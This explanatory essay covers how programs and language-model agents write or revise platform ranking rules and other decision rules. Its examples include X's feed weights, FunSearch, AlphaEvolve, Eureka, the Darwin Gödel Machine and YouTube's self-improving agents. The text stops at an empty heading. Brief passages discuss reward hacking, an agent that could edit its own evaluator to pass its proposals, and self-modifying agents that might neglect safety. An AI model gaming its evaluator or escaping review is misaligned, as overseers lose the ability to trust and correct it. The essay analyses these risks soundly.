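# Machine-Written Decision Rules on Online Platforms: Authorship, Human Control and Accountability

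## What does it mean for a machine to write a platform's decision rules?

Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces handle far more posts, listings and accounts than their staff could judge individually, so software makes most of the decisions. A platform decision system is the software an online service uses to rank, recommend, price, remove or suspend them. A decision rule is whatever determines that software's output for a given input. It can be a line of code, a formula, a written instruction to a language model, or the numbers that a machine-learning model has acquired in training. The simplest kind is an if/then statement, such as the age check in The Guardian's *Franken-algorithms* (2018), which admits a visitor who claims to be 18 and refuses anyone else.

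The social network X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts by rules of this kind. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, scores them and shows 35, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of the code that X published in August 2026. Separate visibility rules determine whether a post is let through, put behind a warning screen or dropped. These rules are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts by accounts the viewer follows, so one person may see a post that another never does. X applies the same approach to whole accounts, using software that looks for signs of spam or automation and locks the accounts that match. In a comment under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), one user described being permanently suspended for "inauthentic behavior" after 15 years on the site, with every appeal refused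 immediately. The complaint is unverified, but it fairly illustrates the kind of decision at issue.

A machine-written rule is a decision rule whose content a program produced, whether or not a person approved it. This definition covers very different arrangements, which a small formula makes easier to tell apart.

### One formula, four stages

Suppose a social network orders each user's feed by this score:

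score = 3 × P(reply) + 1 × P(like)

P(reply) and P(like) are the probabilities that this viewer will reply to the post and like it. The weights are 3 for a reply and 1 for a like. A friend's holiday photograph with a 40% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46. A provocative political post with a 10% chance of a like and a 15% chance of a reply scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so it ranks higher. If the weight on replies were 2, the photograph would rank higher, with 0.44 to the political post's 0.40.

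At stage 1, an engineer chooses which reactions count, how much weight each gets, and that the terms are added together. The score still depends partly on machine learning, because the two probabilities come from a model trained on past behaviour. Real feeds have this structure, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). Models predict the probability of each reaction, the system multiplies each probability by its weight, and the sum decides the order. X's version of August 2026 combined about sixty predictions, with a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Copying a post's link counted for forty times as much as a like, as Antipov (2026) also reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. These weights multiply predictions, so they do not imply that one actual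 reply equals or cancels out ten actual likes.

The choice of weights is far from obvious, and it changes over time. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* reports that in the weights Twitter released in 2023, a like counted as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, so a reply counted as much as 54 likes. By August 2026, a reply counted as much as ten likes. The prediction models changed between those dates, so the two ratios are not strictly comparable.

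At stage 2, a model learns the weights from data. Someone must first supply a reward function, a formula used in training to score how good or bad each outcome is. The engineer might award one point when the viewer opens the app again the next day and subtract one when the viewer hides the post. Training then searches for the weights that would have earned the most points on past data, and might arrive at 0.8 for replies and 1.5 for likes, which puts the holiday photograph first by a wide margin. The program chose those two numbers, but the engineer chose the reward, the data and the shape of the formula, so the result can only be a mixture of replies and likes. Large platforms already do something similar. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about YouTube by Google engineers, cites an earlier method that learns the trade-off between conflicting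 objectives.

A platform can use machine learning throughout the rest of its ranking system without learning the weights that combine predictions into a score. In the description that accompanied its code in early 2026, X claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from its feed, meaning the input signals that engineers used to design by hand. The final score was still a weighted combination of predictions, and in the August release the weights were constants in a configuration file.

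Stage 3 changes the formula itself. An agent, here a language model that acts in a loop with tools such as a code editor and a database, searches the user logs and finds that people who receive angry replies tend to leave. It writes a new factor:

score = (1 − P(hostile)) × (3 × P(reply) + 1 × P(like))

P(hostile) is the probability that any reply will be angry. If that is 60% for the political post and 5% for the photograph, their scores become 0.22 and about 0.44, and their order reverses. The program has now selected a factor as well as its weight. No engineer listed hostility among the options, but people chose the goal in the agent's instructions, the data it could read and the tests its proposals had to pass.

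An agent at YouTube made an edit of almost exactly this form, changing (factorA + factorB) × exprC to factor_new × (factorA + factorB) × exprC, where the new factor drew on a signal of whether the user was actively engaging with content on the site. The YouTube formula is a reward function, so it shapes what the ranking model learns, whereas the toy formula sorts the posts directly. Wang and colleagues point out that older automated tuning could only search the ranges and options that engineers had set in advance. In the toy formula, such tuning could have found a better number than 3 but could not have added hostility as a new factor.

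### How a candidate rule survives

An agent can write new factors much faster than a company can try them on users, so an evaluator has to filter them. The evaluator is the test or measurement that determines which candidate rules are kept, and it usually has several parts.

Suppose the network's goal is for people to still be using the app in three months and to report in surveys that they are satisfied. These outcomes make up its target metric, the slower measure the company uses for its final judgment of a change. YouTube's engineers call theirs a north star metric. Waiting three months to evaluate each of a hundred candidate formulas is impractical, so the agent starts with a proxy metric, a quick measurement used in place of the target metric. For example, it might run a new formula on last week's logs and check how well high scores predict which posts people spent more than thirty seconds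 reading.

A proxy can differ from what it is meant to measure. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that compared the values people reported in a survey with the posts in their feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Ziv Epstein, the study's first author, attributed this to platforms treating engagement as interest because it is easy to measure. The study was observational and used feeds from autumn 2024, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one weight, but it gives a reason to doubt that a formula that predicts replies well also identifies what people want to read.

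Candidates that pass the proxy go on to an A/B test, which gives a changed system to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The network might use the hostility formula for 1% of its users for two weeks. It would also set a guardrail, which is a limit on side effects. For example, reports of abuse must not rise by more than 1%, no matter how many users come back. Wang and colleagues print a guardrail of this type in the instructions for the YouTube agent that ranks candidates for live testing.

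A control point is a step at which a person can approve, alter or stop a change. If an engineer reads the results of the A/B test and decides whether to launch the hostility factor, that decision is a control point. If the software launches the winning version by itself, the engineer's influence on that factor ends earlier, with the choice of metrics and guardrails. Someone may still be able to withdraw the factor later, but by then it will have been applied to all users.

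At stage 4, a system edits the agent that proposes the factors. For example, a second program might review a month of proposals, find that factors about hostility rarely survive their A/B tests, and rewrite the first agent's instructions so that it looks for signs of boredom instead. It might also give the agent a new analysis tool or change how many past experiments the agent can consult. These edits change which formulas the agent proposes, including which ones people never get to see, while leaving the current feed formula as it is. People still choose the target metric and the limits on what the second program may edit. It matters a great deal whether those limits stop it from editing the evaluator, because a program that can rewrite both the agent and the test could make it easier for its own proposals to pass.

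Instructions do have this kind of influence. At YouTube, where people still wrote the prompts, the agent at first proposed only tiny adjustments, such as changing a learning rate from 0.1 to 0.11. Wang and colleagues got bolder proposals by telling it to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation, an instruction that a program would write at stage 4.

### Four questions about any rule

Arguments about machine-written rules often treat four questions as one: who wrote the rule, who can change or stop it, who can explain it, and who must answer for it. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

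A platform's published code may not show whether a person or a program wrote a rule. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who reads X's code releases with the help of a language model, reported that the weight on a predicted "not interested" response was −43.2 in August 2026 and −47.52 in late September. If his figures are right, the penalty grew by exactly a tenth. An engineer may have typed the new number, or a tuning program may have picked it, and the file would look the same. X controls the rule in either case, because it can reverse the change.

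The opposite combination is also possible. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that X's engineers would consider code changes submitted by the public, according to an interview excerpt on Slashdot. A member of the public could then write part of the ranking rule while X decided whether to run it. An agent that submits a factor for approval is in much the same position, except that the company chose the agent and gave it its task.

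Explanation is harder to define, because a person may understand the text of a rule but not its effects. Any engineer could read the machine-written hostility factor above in a few seconds, while the effects of a hand-written multiplier may be much harder to understand. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading that as two to four times the audience, since reach depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other. Only an A/B test could measure the effect on reach. Outsiders also couldn't use the code to find out why a given post reached a given person, because Twitter had withheld the trained models and the data.

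X's first release of 2026 drew a similar complaint. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that the code was redacted and did not permit real auditing. The August release answered part of this by adding the weights and a ranker that, according to Coleman, people outside the company can run. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that X withheld the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, on the ground that spammers would exploit them. A pilot tool lets some users see which labels limit their reach. Someone whose post has disappeared from feeds may thus learn that X has labeled it, but cannot find out what in the post triggered the label.

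Whoever answers for a rule owes the people it affects an account of what happened and, if it did harm, a remedy. The obvious candidate is the company that owns the system. Responsibility is harder to assign within the company, because one employee may have written the agent's prompt, another approved the test results and a third picked the target metric years before. Theories of responsibility disagree about how to divide the blame among them. Being able to explain a rule is separate from being responsible for it. An engineer may be able to explain a suspension rule in full without having had any say in its use, and a company can accept the blame for a suspension that none of its engineers understands.

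### Ullman's worry

Ellen Ullman, a programmer since the 1970s who also writes about the work, raised this concern some years before companies set language-model agents to edit their feeds. When algorithms start to create new algorithms, she told The Guardian in 2018, "it gets farther and farther from human agency". She argued that Facebook does not control its algorithms merely because it makes them and can change them, since they learn and change as they run and the company intervenes only occasionally. The programs also depend on libraries and operating systems, so no one fully understands the whole system in which they run.

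But people still choose the goal and own the system. At all four stages of the feed formula, somebody picked the target metric and the company could switch the ranking off. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, acknowledged that the prediction of replies had been the largest source of "ragebait" in the feed, because angry replies led the system to show people more of what had angered them. Staff then raised the weight on replies to friends' posts, and Bier estimated that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude, as quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He called the change a 15x boost, but the published code adds 15 to a base weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. People found a harmful effect in a learning system and changed a number to reduce it, which is more control than Ullman allowed for.

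They were slow to make the change. The Stanford-led researchers collected their feeds in September and October 2024, and Bier dated the change to about July 2026. The power to change a rule is worth less to users when the people who hold it are slow to notice the rule's effect or to care about it. Whether that power amounts to meaningful control is a separate dispute.

The claim that people choose the goal also needs qualifying when agents write reward functions. Wang and colleagues write that their agent can "redefine the business logic of success". People still controlled the north star metrics, so the engineers did choose the goal in one sense, but the agent wrote the working version of it that the ranking model learned from. How much the agent decides depends on how much the target metric rules out. A manager who asks for more return visits next month has set a goal, but if a feed of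 friends' photographs and a feed of quarrels would both bring people back, the manager has not chosen between them.

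## How can a program write or change decision rules?

Researchers have been building programs that write other programs since the 1980s, and their methods differ mainly in how much people fix in advance. People always supply a search space (the set of rules the method can produce), an evaluator to score the candidates, and some starting code, even if it is nearly empty. An engineer who constrains all of these tightly can expect a variation on a familiar rule. Looser constraints may produce a rule that nobody at the company had thought of, but the result then depends more on the evaluator, because the candidates contain less of the engineer's judgment.

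### Genetic programming

Genetic programming is the oldest of these methods. It keeps a population of programs and tries to improve them over many generations. Selection picks high-scoring programs as parents, mutation makes a random change to a copy of one parent, and crossover combines pieces of two. *EvoAlloc* (2026), a work on program evolution, cites a 1985 paper by Nichael Cramer that described a way to generate simple programs like this.

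Suppose the social network with the formula 3 × P(reply) + P(like) looks for a better one. It takes five posts from last week's logs. A viewer spent more than thirty seconds reading two of them and skipped the other three, which gives six pairs of one read post and one skipped post. The evaluator gives a formula one point for each pair in which it ranks the read post higher. The starting population is the current weighted sum, a formula that multiplies the two probabilities, and one that uses only P(like).

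| Post | P(reply) | P(like) | Read? | Weighted sum | Product | Likes alone | Child: P(like) + P(reply) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 0.02 | 0.40 | yes | 0.46 | 0.008 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Friend's question | 0.20 | 0.15 | yes | 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Political post | 0.15 | 0.10 | no | 0.55 | 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Joke | 0.01 | 0.30 | no | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
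| Prize draw | 0.25 | 0.05 | no | 0.80 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **Pairs in the right order** | | | | **3 of 6** | **4 of 6** | **5 of 6** | **6 of 6** |

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) used a simple cycle of selection and mutation in *AutoML-Zero*, and the network can use the same cycle. The program deletes the oldest formula, here the weighted sum. It then draws a few of the remaining formulas at random and copies the one with the highest score. Only two are left here, so it draws both and copies the likes formula. A random mutation adds a term to the copy, giving P(like) + P(reply). This child puts all six pairs in the right order and takes the deleted formula's place in the population. Crossover might instead have joined the likes formula to the product, giving P(like) + P(reply) × P(like), which gets five pairs right, no better than the likes formula alone.

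The search cut the value of a reply from three likes to one, though nobody told it to. But a perfect score on five posts is weak evidence that the formula works on others. A fiercer political post, with a 35% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like, would score 0.45 under the new formula and outrank both of the posts the viewer read. Experimenters therefore usually hold back some data and test the winning formula on cases the search did not use.

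People define which changes the program may make, so a search limited to P(reply), P(like) and arithmetic could not add the hostility factor. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues point out in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023) that a good set of mutations is hard to design and differs from problem to problem. The method has still produced usable decision rules. One standard problem is to pack items of various sizes into as few bins as possible, placing each item as it arrives. The usual hand-written rules are "first fit", which uses the first bin with enough room, and "best fit", which uses the fullest bin with enough room. Researchers have evolved rules that matched both of these on generated test cases, and rules with a memory of earlier items that did better than best fit.

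### From a menu of layers to basic arithmetic

Automated machine learning (AutoML) often leaves less for the program to determine than genetic programming does. In its simplest form, it only tunes numbers within a set range. Neural architecture search goes further and determines how to assemble a neural network, but usually from layers that experts have already designed.

When a program builds a rule from components that people have chosen, those people may contribute most to the quality of the result. Real and colleagues noted that designers had filled such search spaces with such good options that advanced search methods often did only slightly better than random selection. They also objected that human-designed components bias the results towards human-designed algorithms, and that choosing the components takes up the research time that automation was supposed to save.

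In *AutoML-Zero*, the team tried to remove most of the predefined options. They allowed 65 operations, chosen because people typically learn them by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and every concept specific to machine learning. Each candidate program consisted of three functions, Setup, Predict and Learn, which all began empty. A mutation could insert or remove an instruction, replace a whole function with random instructions, or change one detail, such as where an instruction stores its result.

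Almost all programs in so large a space are useless, and the team estimates that those that learn even a trivial task can be as rare as one in a trillion. Random search therefore failed, and evolution had to go through a huge number of candidates. The software tested between 2,000 and 10,000 programs per second on each processor core, partly by recognising programs that behaved identically and reusing their scores. Evolution started from empty functions and arrived at a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, the standard way to adjust a network's weights. Google Research's *AutoML-Zero*, a plain-language account of the project, says that the search also rediscovered linear regression. On small image-classification tasks, with more operations available, it found programs that outperformed a simple neural network. It also adapted to conditions such as scarce training data, for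 which it produced programs that used something like dropout, a technique that adds noise to keep a model from memorising its examples.

Even here, people chose the operations, the layout of the memory, the order in which the three functions ran, and the tasks. The evaluator also withheld each correct answer until Predict had finished, so that programs could not simply copy it. To avoid picking an algorithm that had done well by chance, the team chose among the finished candidates on a second set of tasks, then tested the best one on held-out images and on three other datasets.

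### Language models that propose code

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, kept the evolutionary loop but replaced random mutation with a language model. The model had learned common patterns from human-written code, so its edits were more likely than random ones to run and make sense. The name is short for "searching in the function space", because FunSearch looks for a program that solves the problem, whereas most computer searches look for the solution directly.

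A FunSearch user writes an evaluator and a skeleton, a program with one important function left open. In the bin-packing version, the skeleton uses the open function to score every bin for each new item, then puts the item into the bin with the highest score. The search began with best fit as that function. At each step, the software draws two earlier versions from its database, favouring those that scored well, and shows them to the model in order of score, with an empty third version to complete. The software then runs the completed version, discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.

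A search like this can settle too early on one idea. FunSearch therefore keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands. Every four hours it clears the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

FunSearch found better rules for bin packing than the standard ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how far the number of bins each rule used exceeded a theoretical minimum. On the largest of four standard test sets, best fit exceeded it by 4.94% and FunSearch's rule by 2.47%. On 100,000 simulated items whose sizes followed a distribution common in scheduling, best fit exceeded it by 3.79% and FunSearch's rule by 0.03%. Several of the evolved rules shared an easily explained strategy. They used a nearly full bin only if the item fit very tightly, and otherwise chose a bin that would have useful space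 left over.

The researchers believed that the model made little use of the problem's context, and they described it as a source of varied, valid programs "with occasionally interesting ideas". FunSearch needed about a million samples from the model to produce its results, and on one mathematical problem only four of 140 runs found the record-breaking solution. If the researchers are right, much of FunSearch's success came from the evaluator and the skeleton, both of which people had written.

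AlphaEvolve, its May 2025 successor, gives the language model a larger role. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe the loop in *AlphaEvolve* as follows.

1. The user provides a complete program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluation function that returns one or more scores. Everything outside the marked blocks stays as it is.
2. The software picks a parent program and several others from its database and puts them into a prompt, together with their scores and any background the user has supplied.
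3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to put in its place. The 2025 version used a fast Gemini model for most proposals and a stronger, slower one for occasional better suggestions.
4. Evaluators run the edited program. The user can arrange the tests in order of difficulty, so that weak candidates fail early and cheaply.
5. The database stores promising programs with their scores, ready for the next round.

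FunSearch evolved a single Python function of ten or twenty lines. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, spend hours testing one candidate and optimize several metrics at once. It needs thousands of samples from the model, while FunSearch needed millions.

Two optional features automate more of the work. A language model can grade qualities that are hard to express in code, such as how simple a program is, and the system uses these grades when choosing which programs to keep. The system can also evolve the instructions in its own prompts alongside the programs. When the team switched off prompt evolution in one test, the results got worse.

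The method works only where software can do the scoring. Novikov and colleagues acknowledged that this excludes tasks that need manual experiments, and focused on mathematics and computing. A platform that wants to evolve a feed formula must therefore score it by a proxy metric or build live experiments into the evaluator.

### A machine-written rule in Google's data centres

The best-documented rule that AlphaEvolve has put into service assigns jobs to computers. Google's scheduling system, Borg, must choose a machine for each incoming job. If a machine runs out of memory while many of its processors are idle, those processors are stranded, because no further job can use them. AlphaEvolve started from the rule then in production and evolved a replacement short enough to write on one line:

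score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 free cores and 16 free gigabytes has c = 0.5 and m = 0.5, so it scores −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. A machine with 4 free cores and 80 free gigabytes has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, so it scores −(0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 5) = −5.8. The rule ranks the first machine higher. On the second, the job would leave 2 cores and 72 gigabytes of memory free, and later jobs might be unable to use much of that memory. The two ratios, m/c and c/m, penalise this imbalance, while c and m penalise taking a large share of the free capacity.

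The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres, which replayed historical records of jobs and capacity. Engineers then tested the winning rule on recent records that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and installed it across all of Google's machines. Novikov and colleagues reported that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and that measurements after the launch confirmed the simulator's results. The rule had been in production for more than a year when Google DeepMind published its announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). The figures are Google's own, but the company had a strong interest in measuring the savings correctly, since it pays for the computers.

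Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to make the same choice. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. An engineer can work out by hand, as above, why the code sent a job to one machine rather than another, whereas a neural network's choice would depend on a large number of learned weights.

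Scheduling is also unusually forgiving of bad rules. Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job, so a bad rule would waste capacity but would not send a job to a machine that cannot run it. A feed formula likewise orders only the posts that other rules have let through, but the order itself affects users. A data centre can also be simulated far more accurately than the daily choices of a few million people about whether to open an app.

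Other uses of AlphaEvolve needed closer human checking. It achieved a 32% speedup in a heavily optimised piece of code used to run language models, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. It also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, and the chip's designers validated the change. The gain was modest because software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement.

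### Code-evolving agents in 2026

AlphaEvolve, once an internal project, has since become a product. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google now uses it regularly in designing its AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's cache, a job that had previously taken people months. It also reduced redundant writing in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. The advertising group WPP used it to refine models of campaign data and reported a 10% gain in accuracy over its manual work. These figures come from Google and from customers it chose to feature.

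Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all customers in July 2026, when product manager Tom Beyer announced the wider release in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*. The division of labour has changed little. The customer still supplies a baseline algorithm and goals, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* still separates the block that the system may change from the surrounding code that it may not. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the tool to computing on encrypted data, a programmer likewise starts by writing instructions, an initial program and an evaluator.

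Companies can use open-source alternatives to Google's version. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), can run on Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that anyone can download, and tests each candidate in an isolated sandbox with limits on time and memory. *Autopoiesis* (2026), a paper on systems for serving language models, cites Meta's KernelEvolve, an agent that writes low-level code for Meta's AI hardware. Because the loop is so easy to obtain, the harder part for most companies is likely to be getting a good evaluator.

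### Language models that write reward functions

Language models can also write reward functions. Small mistakes in a reward function can teach the wrong behaviour, and people find it hard to write a good one. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were suboptimal.

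Eureka uses a language model, GPT-4, to write reward functions. The model receives a sentence describing a task for a simulated robot, such as spinning a pen in its fingers, and the simulator's source code with any existing reward removed. It writes 16 candidate reward functions, and the software trains a robot controller with each one that runs. A separate fitness function then scores the trained controllers by how well they do the task. The model next receives the best reward function and a report on how each of its components changed during training, and writes 16 revisions. A full search has five such rounds, and the team ran five searches for each task.

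The report is useful because a single score gives the model little information about what to repair. If one component hardly changed during training, the model can rescale or replace it. The model's revisions ranged from new numbers to new components. In one example, it changed a constant from 20 to 30, then put an upper limit on a term for the distance between fingers and object, then added a penalty for spinning too fast. Ordinary tuning could have made only the first of these edits.

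Ma and colleagues reported that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. This figure seems to count ties as wins, because it matches the 24 tasks on which Eureka's rewards performed better than or on par with the human rewards (all nine in one suite and 15 of 20 in the other). The comparison was otherwise demanding, because the team used training settings that other researchers had tuned to suit the human rewards.

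People still defined success. For the tasks with two robot hands, the fitness function recorded whether the robot had completed the task, and GPT-4 worked out how to reward progress towards it. A recommendation system has no equivalent test. Comparing their work with Eureka, Wang and colleagues note that a simulation gives immediate feedback, whereas evidence of user satisfaction is noisy and takes days or weeks to arrive.

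### Programs that edit their own code

In all the methods described so far, the search program stays the same while the rules it produces change. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from a 2007 paper, removes this limit. The machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a formal proof that the change is beneficial. If the proof is sound and its assumptions are true, the change cannot make the machine worse by the standard its designers chose.

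Almost no practical change can meet this condition. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that receives an extra tool for running tests. The tool would probably help, but it might confuse an agent used to another set-up, and no one can prove in advance which will happen. Instead of requiring a proof, the paper's system makes the change, measures the new version on a coding benchmark and records the result.

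The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a simple agent, a language model that has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. The software keeps an archive of agents and repeatedly chooses one to be a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring but giving every agent some chance of being chosen. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes a feature that might have helped, and writes that feature into a copy of its own code. The new agent is first tested on ten tasks to see whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it joins the archive and goes on to more tasks.

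Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had given themselves tools for viewing and replacing selected lines, whereas the original agent could only handle whole files. They had also started making several attempts at a problem and having a language model choose the best. The changes also worked with a newer language model, where the original agent scored 19% and the evolved agent scored 59.5%.

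The experiment had two controls. In one, the original agent made all the changes but never adopted any of them, and progress soon levelled off. In the other, the software kept only the latest agent, so one bad change held back every later version. The full system could return to older branches. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a Gödel machine would have rejected both.

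A better test score is much weaker evidence than a proof. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search but 30.7% on the full set. The original agent scored about 14% on both. Some of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the tasks used to select the best agent, as with the toy formula and its five posts. The design also rests on the assumption that getting better at coding problems makes an agent better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out a property such as safety, repeated self-modification could lead agents to neglect it more. They kept the agents in sandboxes with time limits, monitored the changes and found no sign of harmful behaviour.

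For the feed, this is the fourth stage of automation, where a program edits the agent that writes the formulas. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its underlying language model, the benchmark or the procedure for choosing parents, the last two of which were set by people. A run took about two weeks. Zhang and colleagues left changes to the parent-selection procedure for future work, and research has since moved in this direction. *EvoAlloc*, from October 2026, presents a "self-evolving" agent that allocates resources among the steps of program evolution. *Autopoiesis* cites a system called EvoX for "meta-evolution", which suggests that the search method evolves too.

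The table sets out what each method may change and what people still fix.

| Method | What the program may change | Evaluator | Starting code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming | Programs within reach of the mutations and crossovers that people allow | A score on chosen test cases | A first population of programs |
| Architecture search | The arrangement of layers that experts designed | Performance on chosen data | The layers and the training method |
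| AutoML-Zero | Sequences of 65 basic operations | Prediction error on small image tasks | Three empty functions |
| FunSearch | One function inside a fixed skeleton | A fast scoring program | The skeleton and a first version of the function |
| AlphaEvolve | The blocks of code that the user marks | One or more automatic scores | A complete program, which may be crude |
| Eureka | The reward function | A fitness score for the trained robot | Simulator code and a task description |
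| Gödel machine | Any of its own code | A proof that the change is beneficial | An initial problem solver |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's tools, prompts and workflow | Scores on coding benchmarks | One agent with two tools and a frozen language model |

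## How do agents rewrite ranking systems at YouTube and Meta?

YouTube and Meta use language-model agents to write changes to the models that rank videos, advertisements and search suggestions. Engineers at both companies start the agent and look at its output, but how closely they supervise it in between varies widely. The companies' engineers wrote nearly all the public accounts of these systems, so they chose what to measure and what to publish.

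### YouTube's two-level problem

On YouTube's watch page, a model ranks the suggested videos. It learns from past sessions to estimate the long-term value of each ordering, and the reward function defines what counts as value. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers in the data.

Wang and colleagues call the weights θ. They use Φ for everything that engineers normally settle before training starts: the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the architecture (the arrangement of the model's layers) and the reward function. Improving the system then means solving one problem inside another:

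lower level: θ*(Φ) = arg min over θ of L(D; θ, Φ)

upper level: Φ* = arg max over Φ of E[M(θ*(Φ))], subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

D is the training data, L is the loss, M is the set of north star metrics and E is an expected value. G covers costs such as training, which must stay within the limit C. The lower line selects the weights that minimize the loss for a given set-up. The upper line selects the set-up whose trained model does best with real users.

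Ordinary training software solves the lower problem. Engineers used to work on the upper one by hand, but YouTube has now given it to agents. A model can do well on the lower problem and badly on the upper one. If the reward counted only clicks, a model could predict it accurately and achieve a low loss while filling the page with misleading thumbnails and leaving users worse off. Only tests on live users can detect this, and they are slow, so Wang and colleagues split the work between a fast agent that tests ideas on stored data and a slow agent that uses live traffic to test the ideas that pass.

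### The fast agent

The two agents share an Experiment Journal, which records each past code change, its results on stored data and, if it was tested live, its results with users. The fast agent, which the paper calls the Offline Agent, gets a new prompt built from this journal, the current production configuration and a list of objectives. The prompt also gives it the role of an expert machine-learning engineer. Engineers can add instructions to steer the agent towards a research area.

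The prompt includes a plain-language guardrail to keep regressions in "Metric#3" from exceeding 1%. Wang and colleagues intend such instructions to prevent reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. But a language model may not follow them correctly, so the limit is firm only if software or an engineer also checks the number.

The agent writes short edits to the production file. When the engineers asked for the whole file, the model often left out parameters it should have kept or made syntax errors. Short edits are also small enough that a prompt can hold around a hundred past experiments. In a test with six runs of 70 ideas each, the agent reached a normalised loss of −0.84 with the full history and 1.05 with none, where lower is better. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Flash model gave 0.85. There is only thin evidence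 for the expert role, which Wang and colleagues also call "critical". Without it the loss was −0.52, with an interval (−1.43 to 0.38) that overlaps heavily with that of the full version (−1.70 to −0.01).

The engineers split the fast agent into roles, because a single agent with the whole codebase in its prompt became confused by irrelevant material.

The optimizer role looks for a better training procedure. It replaced one standard procedure, Adagrad, with another, RMSprop, and chose new settings for it. It also made training eight times faster. The architecture role rewrites the layers of the network. After hundreds of attempts, it proposed a gated design, in which one path through the network computes values and a second computes a number between 0 and 1 for each value. Multiplying the two lets the model reduce unhelpful values. The agent can judge both kinds of change by the loss because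 what the model has to predict stays the same.

The agent in the reward role cannot use the loss to judge its changes, since those changes alter what the model has to predict. A model trained on clicks alone will have a lower loss than one trained on clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The agent instead queries user logs for signals that correlate with the behaviour YouTube wants, writes them into the reward and trains a model on the result. It then calculates a proxy metric, such as how closely the model's predictions match instances of long watching. A reward that encourages long watching for bad reasons would do well on this proxy.

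### The slow agent

Candidates that do well on stored data pass to the second agent, the Online Agent, which works through five steps.

1. It ranks all the candidates in the journal, using both offline and live results, and picks the top few.
2. It trains the new ones and checks that training has worked properly.
3. It assigns some of YouTube's live traffic to the trained models.
4. It collects the north star metrics and writes them into the journal, where the fast agent will read them.
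5. It shuts down the experiments of candidates that have dropped out of the top group.

A language model thus decides which experimental versions of the ranking some users receive, and when to withdraw them. Wang and colleagues write that engineers need only present the initial research idea to the fast agent and review the metrics that the slow agent has collected. On this account, nobody has to approve an individual version before it reaches live users.

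It is less clear who approves a full launch. An engineer presumably does, since reviewing metrics would be pointless if the reviewer could not reject a change. But according to the paper's abstract, the system can "autonomously generate, train, and deploy" model changes, and the abstract describes no role for engineers beyond the review.

### What the changes achieved

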